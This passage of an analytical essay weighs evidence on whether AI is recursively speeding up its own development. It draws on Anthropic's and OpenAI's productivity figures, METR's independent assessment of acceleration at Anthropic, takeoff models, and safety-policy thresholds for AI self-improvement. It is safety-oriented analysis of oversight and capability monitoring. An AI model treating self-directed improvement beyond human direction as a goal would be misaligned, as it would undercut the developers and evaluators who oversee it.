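All of these effects are elasticities. Research effort is estimated to rise 9 per cent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 per cent, so the first effect is a little under 0.6. The two revenue effects would then have to contribute just over 0.4 in total. If engineers' real uplift was only 1.4 times, the first effect is about 0.14, and revenue would have to supply nearly all of the feedback.

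The condition assumes that investment in compute and data grows in proportion to revenue, which may not be true while investors provide most of the money. Also, a single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't until chip production grows.

Epoch AI's GATE model gives this loop a larger role. In GATE, investment drives research on algorithms, whereas in Davidson's model better algorithms also feed directly into research. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, this difference makes GATE's takeoff less aggressive. They prefer Davidson's approach. They also object to the default limit chosen for future gains in software efficiency in GATE, which is a factor of 10,000, compared with the factor of a trillion chosen in Davidson's model.

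### Is full RSI necessary?

Progress can accelerate without full recursive self-improvement. People could keep directing the research while AI does a growing share of it, or revenue and better chips could supply any feedback the research loop lacks. These routes could lead to AI far beyond human level, though this would probably take years.

An explosion within months on existing chips is different, because any work left to people soon limits the speed of research. At a speed-up of 250 times, everything that AI can't accelerate has to fit into 0.4 per cent of the time the research used to take, and at 2,000 times, into 0.05 per cent. Better choices of experiments could loosen these limits, but people would have almost no time to direct the research. The last stages of *AI 2027* therefore require full automation, or something very close to it, but the broader claim that AI will speed up its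 own development does not.

### Is full RSI sufficient?

Full RSI doesn't guarantee an explosion even in the forecasts that predict one. In *Takeoff Forecast*, AI does all the research from the second milestone onwards, but the 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence extends beyond 2100. At least a tenth of the simulated futures therefore don't reach it this century. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their slowest cases are probably too slow, and more training compute would help, but they don't treat an explosion as automatic.

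Davidson's estimates are more cautious. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his 2023 model gave a 65 per cent chance that progress would accelerate through software alone after full automation, typically raising effective compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. By 2025 he expected about a 50 per cent chance that full automation would compress three years of normal progress into one. If that estimate is right, and Clark is right that there is a 60 per cent chance of AI building its successor unaided by the end of 2028, the chance that AI does so and that this compression follows is about 30 per cent.

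## What company progress reports show and what they assume

Clark told Axios that he was looking at "a technological trend where, if anything, the speed will accelerate further". A month later, he and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's evidence for this trend in *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI released its own measurements in September 2026 and later added figures for October. Both companies provide good evidence that AI now does much of their engineering, but much less evidence that each model's help makes the next one arrive sooner.

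### How Anthropic argues for the step

Favaro and Clark observe that Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. "Taken far enough, and given enough compute", they write, this trend "points to" a system that could design and develop its own successor. They divide the trend into stages. At first people wrote all the code, then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later they used coding agents that could write entire files. Current agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. They date the last stage, in which agents build and train models, "20XX?".

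Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI systems already do much of the work of AI development.
2. Every ability that Anthropic can measure has kept improving.
3. If this continues, AI may acquire the research judgment it still lacks.
4. An AI system with that judgment and enough compute could build its own successor.

Anthropic supports the first two claims with data. The fourth is almost true by definition, because a system that can do all the work of building a successor can build one. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third.

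Favaro and Clark make this claim more plausible by comparing Claude to an employee. New staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff get a goal and choose the method, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. They say Claude has reached the middle stage. The comparison makes the last stage look like just another promotion, but many excellent engineers would be poor at setting a company's research agenda.

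The essay is more careful than some of the coverage it received. Favaro and Clark write that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Clark claimed that AI systems "could become capable enough" to build their successors in the near future, but Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) presented him as calling this "the likely next step". Scientific American reported Anthropic as claiming that AI systems may be "on the cusp" of building successors "with little human input". That wording makes the event sound closer and also lowers the standard for it, since Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for fully autonomous development.

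### Three possible futures

Under the heading "What if we're wrong?", Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters most. They reply that most progress is incremental, and that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that everything depends on judgment, but it strengthens the objection about compute. If progress depends mainly on the number of experiments, it depends on chips, and Claude can help a company use its chips better but can't supply more of them.

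They then describe three futures. In one, the trend stalls, and they list the possible obstacles more openly than most advocates of an intelligence explosion do. Their exponential curves might turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Research judgment might not improve with more compute and data. Chip factories, power grids or a sudden shock to the compute supply might hold progress back.

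Favaro and Clark nevertheless consider a stall unlikely, because every ability they can measure has followed the same curve, which has not begun to flatten. This is weak evidence against an S-curve, which looks much like an exponential until it begins to flatten. This evidence also covers only the abilities they can measure. Research judgment is one of the hardest to measure, and their best test of it used moments when the human researcher had chosen badly.

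In the future they consider most likely, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Favaro and Clark call full RSI, the last of the three, plausible if technical trends continue and AI systems develop "the capabilities inherent to transformative human ingenuity". The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the main dispute is whether AI will develop those capabilities. They add that the pace of progress would then depend entirely on how much compute was available, or on how fast AI systems found ways to use it more efficiently. Later they describe AI as "building itself ever faster", but they don't explain why each successor should take less time to build than the last. Each might take longer if the supply of chips stayed fixed and ideas became harder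 to find.

They are more cautious about the effects outside the laboratory. They write that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industries produce goods or how societies organise themselves. For example, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

### From more output to compounding acceleration

The least supported claim in *When AI builds itself* is that "compounding acceleration" would follow even if Claude never developed good research taste. Favaro and Clark call this a "conservative reading" of their evidence, reasoning that each person could steer far more work than before.

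Research would then be faster than it used to be, but it wouldn't necessarily keep getting faster. Suppose a company's algorithms double in efficiency every year, and AI then makes its research four times as fast. Each doubling now takes three months. If later models add nothing further, each doubling will still take at least three months. Anthropic's data on present productivity can't show whether each new model adds enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

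Favaro and Clark may mean something more modest by "compounding". Two successive 10 per cent gains in efficiency make a total gain of 21 per cent, so gains compound even if they arrive at a steady rate. If they mean only this, their evidence fits the claim. But efficiency gains compounded in the same way when people did all the research, so compounding in this sense doesn't distinguish a feedback loop from ordinary progress.

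The size of the predicted gain also fits poorly with Favaro and Clark's estimate, elsewhere in the essay, that direction-setting is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, each would have to become 100 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people could then take up no more than 1 per cent of the original effort, or 0.1 per cent if they were to match 100,000 people. If direction-setting took up 5 per cent, it would allow only the 20-fold gain calculated earlier. The limit would be looser if a single good direction could keep many more agents busy.

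### From past curves to abilities not yet shown

Anthropic also relies on METR's time horizons. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Favaro and Clark report that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. If this continues, they expect that in 2026 AI will complete tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

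Their arithmetic is correct. A time horizon of 12 hours in March 2026 that doubles every four months reaches about 57 hours by the end of that year and about 460 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks, by the end of 2027. However, the three models don't illustrate the acceleration. The horizon doubled about four and a half times between the first and the second, but only three times between the second and the third. Three models from one company are too few to show a slowdown, and the wider trend did speed up. But AI companies were also buying far more compute during these years, so AI didn't necessarily cause the speedup.

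The extrapolation also assumes that as AI agents become able to do longer tasks, they will become able to build a successor. A task that takes a person several weeks can still have a clear goal and an automatic test. Choosing which of many promising changes to include in an expensive training run might stay difficult however long an agent can work without help.

Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions come closer to real AI development. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes. Favaro and Clark say this would normally take two to three days.

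This is strong evidence that AI can do difficult engineering. But these records count a task as open-ended if the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. In the example, the engineer already knew which problem needed solving. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded. Anthropic also notes that changes in the work people give Claude can affect the success rate in the short term.

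### What Anthropic's output figures measure

Anthropic's best-known figures are about how much its staff produce. They mostly bear on whether AI can do the research, and none directly tests whether each improvement in AI helps research enough to produce the next one.

| Measure | Result | Link it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges, May 2026 | More than 80% | AI can do the research, but only the coding |
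| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | AI can do the research, but only the coding |
| Staff's median estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times | AI adds to the supply of research labour |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, September 2026 index | 26% | AI can do the research, including part of the management |

Anthropic reports that Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent. It considers the latter figure conservative, because it can't attribute every line and the remainder includes automatically generated code. But the figure measures only who wrote the code. It would be just as high if engineers had stopped writing code and spent all the time they saved checking Claude's work.

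The figure for code per engineer does show a change in output. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged then. The 1.6 figure is a rough upper estimate, because Claude's share is more than 80 per cent and some of the rest is automatically generated. Even so, it suggests that most of Claude's code added to what engineers already produced rather than replacing it.

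Extra code can be worth less than the code a company would have written anyway. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would otherwise not have happened. If the company would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, they were presumably worth less to it than that time, and a productivity figure that counts the full four years would be too high.

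Anthropic says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. The overstatement could be large. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Writing code is only one step towards a release, and the later steps may not speed up as much. In an AI company, the closest equivalent to a release is a change that improves a full training run. A team could write eight times as much code and run many more experiments but find only slightly more such changes.

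The gap between output and results could narrow. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, though some disagree. Claude also reviews every proposed code change, and Anthropic found in a retrospective test that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. If AI can take over checking code reliably as well as writing it, more of its work will reach the finished model.

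### Why self-estimates can mislead

The survey deals with the problem of extra work better than the code count does. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. This estimate is a better measure of what matters for the loop than a count of lines, because it concerns work the company wanted done.

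But people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and even whether it does. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Mythos Preview, so the trial doesn't rule out a real gain at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark cite METR's research on this problem and expect the true gain in March to have been "somewhat lower" than four times. They don't estimate the difference, but it could be large, given the gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers.

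Even a perfectly accurate survey of this kind would combine the gains from every model up to Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show how much the latest ones added.

### Leading a quarter of the research

Unlike the code figures, the September 2026 index covers who leads the work as well as who carries it out. If Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, it is hard to argue that AI only speeds up the writing of code. Claude is still far from autonomous, since it leads this work under human supervision and does not lead most of the research.

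The index also can't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose that the work Claude now leads used to take up 26 per cent of researchers' time. Even if Claude finished it instantly, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), not counting any help Claude gives with the other 74 per cent. The speedup also depends on how important Claude's work is. Claude could lead many small investigations while people decide on the few changes that determine how good the next model will be.

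### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI drew similar conclusions from different data. When it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace, because eight hours spent on a failed approach count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

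In its later update, OpenAI separates the inputs to research, such as agents and compute, from the research process and from its outputs, which are improvements in what models can do. This division is useful because inputs can grow much faster than outputs.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
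| The same at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Agents' success on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Agents' success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The median researcher's use of agents rose almost fourfold in about two months. Over seven months, agents' success rates doubled on the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold on the longer ones. The success rates are much better evidence than usage that AI is becoming able to do research, because they cover tasks researchers wanted done and count as successes only those that agents finished on their own.

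The rates also vary widely by type of work, which OpenAI calls "jagged" uplift. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report is that researchers asked colleagues for help less often. They posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People can overestimate how much an agent helps them, but they are unlikely to stop asking colleagues for help unless they can get it elsewhere. This suggests that agents have removed an obstacle to research,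 though OpenAI does not estimate how much time researchers used to lose to it.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and 30 per cent of its compute. OpenAI presents these answers as a sign of how much researchers value the tools, but they can also be used to make a rough estimate of uplift.

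If a team of 100 would give up 40 per cent of its staff to keep its agents, it considers 60 people with agents about as good as 100 without them. By that estimate, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. If agents made each person four times as productive, the team should be willing to give up 75 per cent of its staff, because 25 people with agents would match 100 without them.

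The gain to research as a whole would be smaller, since research also needs compute. If labour again accounts for one-third of research effort and compute for the rest, a 1.7-fold uplift per person raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.2. The answer about compute implies nearly the same gain, a factor of about 1.3, because a team that would give up 30 per cent of its compute thinks the agents make up for that loss.

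These figures are only a rough guide, because the question was hypothetical and researchers may have other reasons for not wanting to lose colleagues. Some may also have imagined using older agents rather than none, which would make their answers understate the total gain from AI. But the estimate of 1.7 lies within the range from METR's survey, and both are far below four. Asking people what they would give up may also produce more careful answers than asking how productive they feel, because every answer means losing something.

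### Experiments and compute

Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to the adoption of its coding agent, Codex, but acknowledges that its available compute also grew significantly. The rise could therefore come from better agents, more chips or both. The same problem weakens Naam's comparison of tokens with experiments, which supports the opposite conclusion.

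A series of safety restrictions provided better evidence on the role of computing power. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and limited work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

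OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable when new controls restrict one use of it, because researchers find other uses. The episode also fits the view that the supply of chips limits research at the company. If ideas or labour had been the main constraint, more of the chips might have stood idle. However, a week of figures is not enough to judge how useful the replacement experiments were. Researchers may have moved to much less promising work because the chips were available.

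### From faster work to self-improvement

OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic about inferring faster progress from faster work. In its September report, OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for agent use, code and experiments. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort, and says that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. It calls its findings "consistent with" many staff members' impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. That describes the evidence fairly, but any estimate of the size of the acceleration still depends on the impressions of people who use the tools all day.

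OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems increasingly help to improve their successors. Kumari attributes this expectation to the growing use of AI in AI research. Whether growing use supports the expectation depends on how RSI is defined. OpenAI's October update defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", which OpenAI's researchers believe is already happening. Pachocki also made the much stronger claim that future systems could increasingly "drive their own development". Growing use supports that claim only if AI eventually takes over choosing research directions, and high-level planning still made up very little of what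 OpenAI's agents wrote.

OpenAI also rates its models' self-improvement capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that no model in that family reached the framework's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold but its sister model, Sol, did not (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The rating helps OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, and the company increased its monitoring in response to Astra's rating. A model can need stronger safeguards because of what it contributes to research, even if those contributions don't create a self-sustaining loop of improvement. To detect such a loop, OpenAI would have to measure how much each new model speeds up work on the next.

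## What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic has allowed METR to check some of its statements about automated research against private data. One was Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it.

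Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

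METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, which Anthropic's argument did not account for. Claims that self-improvement is far off therefore need evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, as do claims that it is close. Outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's evidence because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied substantially on private material, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

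### How METR measured the acceleration

METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

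The reviewers saw far more than any outsider had before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a list that includes training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, records of which staff had contributed which advances, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

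METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI points aren't directly comparable.

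To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a break and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9. METR found that ratio for the period since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic's models made about two years' progress at the old rate in the past year.

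METR's overall judgment was more cautious than this interval. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of the METR staff on the project held this view.

The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, in which case part of the acceleration comes from a low baseline, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

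thezvi says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump can look like a faster trend. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 9 points, the year's total is 19 even though nothing else has sped up. The unreleased models make this explanation harder to believe because they kept improving after the jump, but they had only a modest effect on the estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety report published with that model, had given a ratio of 1.7, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

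METR gave further reasons for doubt, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Most news reports included the factor of two, but several headlines omitted that it applied only to well-specified tasks. This restriction matters because choosing research directions, where AI has seemed weakest, is not a well-specified task.

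### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster AI progress is not necessarily caused by AI helping to develop AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented those models without help from AI.

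METR estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this a guess with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, and it found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasoning.

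If the estimate is taken at face value, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, somewhat less than a doubling. A ratio of 1.9 means extra progress equal to 0.9 times the old pace, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72.

The figure also combines the effect of better models with the effect of running many more copies of them. For self-improvement, the first effect is feedback, while the second partly reflects spending on inference compute, an outside input like hiring. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used for internal coding shows how large the second effect could be. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents, but the published conclusions don't separate the two effects.

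Staff reports suggest that the models are helping more. According to the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these numbers as very weak evidence. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In the wider survey by METR (2026), people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work but thought AI had made them 3 times as fast.

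Other estimates of the gain also vary widely. Kwa (2026) argued that if the code was as good as before, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He added that others at METR disagreed. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had explained that for a fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as letting every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast, and called this very unlikely at the time.

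METR was told that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the acceleration, if real, happened without full automation, as the May review had warned it could.

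METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips is about to stop the loop. If labour and compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress without more or better experiments. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to capability, overall progress could then be at most 1.5 times as fast, the bottom of METR's interval.

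METR had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. That uncertainty is missing from "No bottlenecks", which The Indian Express listed among its key takeaways, and from thezvi's statement that there were no clear bottlenecks in the way.

### What redaction hides

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of an assessment of about 100 pages that METR gave Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

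Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. The complaint is fair, and METR largely accepts it, conceding that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Outsiders can examine the scores of released models, but a single jump might explain those scores. Publishing everything might not resolve the question either, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it.

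McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

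This is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but secrecy makes the central question harder to answer. The hidden drivers could be better ways of using AI in research or new training methods that happened to work well, and rivals could copy either. A better way of using AI would suggest that the loop has become stronger, whereas a training method that people discovered might speed up progress only for a while.

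METR's independence is also open to question. Anthropic invited the reviewers, chose what to withhold from them in a few sensitive cases and controlled what they could publish. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence of rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm them. However, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. thezvi also says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so their prior beliefs probably don't explain the result.

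He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the assessment at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

Newer terms may allow METR to publish more. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to what its own risk assessors have. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its models are improving.

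### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
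- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

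METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, so it objected to how Anthropic described its evidence as well as to the conclusions Anthropic drew from it.

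thezvi says that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. By early November, Anthropic had gone further. In the registration document for its share sale, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks that Anthropic has already met the policy's threshold. This is plausible, but the published figures don't establish it. METR's best estimate is that recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as the average from March 2024 to October 2025, slightly short of a doubling. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, and if that rate was higher than the average, the relevant ratio would be below 1.9. However, Anthropic can meet the first condition merely by expecting a doubling, and the second requires only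 a plausible link to AI.

The policy's threshold requires only that progress be twice as fast as it used to be, so meeting it would not show that self-improvement sustains itself.

### From a doubled pace to a compounding one

An average over one year can't show whether progress is still speeding up. The table compares four ways AI could speed up progress in the simple Jones model. It assumes that returns to research are 1 and that research effort and algorithmic efficiency would each triple every year without AI. An average pace of 2 means two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

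| How AI multiplies research effort | Efficiency after one year | Average pace over the year | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it once | 5 times | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Raises it 3.5 times, once | 8 times | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Rises from 2 to 6 times | 9 times | 2 | 2 |
| Rises from 1 to 9 times | 9 times | 2 | 3 |

A one-time boost fades because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. A company whose AI raised research effort 3.5-fold and then stopped improving could match METR's ratio of 1.9 for the year, but by the end it would be progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before the boost. AI's contribution has to triple over the year just to keep progress at double the original pace, because at that pace efficiency rises ninefold instead of threefold. In the last row, AI's contribution grows fast enough for the pace to keep rising.

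METR's evidence counts against the fading cases. The newest models finished training in September and October, and METR described the faster pace as current and thought AI's contribution was growing. But a single slope for the whole period can't distinguish the last two rows, which have the same average but lead to very different futures. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 as METR added newer models, which would fit a pace that is still increasing, but the change is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

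### What this implies for the 15 per cent threshold

If the doubled pace were steady, the third row of the table would imply that the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. AI's contribution triples while efficiency rises ninefold, or two triplings, so the contribution grows at half the percentage rate of efficiency. Growth in staff and chips supplies the other half, and the pace would fall if those outside inputs stopped growing.

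More generally, if staff and chips keep growing as before and the pace settles at *m* times its old level, the strength of the loop is 1 − 1/*m*. At a strength of 1, which corresponds to the threshold of 15 per cent more research effort per ECI point, the loop could maintain the pace on its own.

| Lasting increase in pace | Strength of the loop | Gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
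| 1.4 times (all developers) | 0.29 | 4% |
| 1.5 times (low end of METR's interval) | 0.33 | 5% |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate) | 0.47 | 7% |
| 2.8 times (high end of METR's interval) | 0.64 | 10% |

If only 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI, the figure for METR's estimate falls from 7 to about 6 per cent. These results are close to the earlier estimate of 9 per cent, although they are based on model scores rather than engineers' views of their own productivity. On this reading, METR found that AI contributes much more than many people expected, but that this contribution would not keep speeding up progress by itself.

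The calculation assumes that the pace has settled, so every possible ratio gives a strength below 1. A loop above that threshold would never settle, so the formula can't detect one. If the pace was still rising in October, the true strength could be well above 0.47, and it could have passed 1 for the latest models even if the average for the year was much lower.

The staff polls allow a rough check on the latest models. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Suppose the two are six points apart, which is about three months' progress if Anthropic's models now gain two points a month, up from one. A doubling over six points is about 12 per cent a point, just under the 15 per cent threshold. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the gain is about 4 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, the models would have to be less than five points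 apart in the first case and less than two in the second. METR put little trust in the polls, so this check can't show whether the loop has passed the threshold.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She starts by working out how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double.

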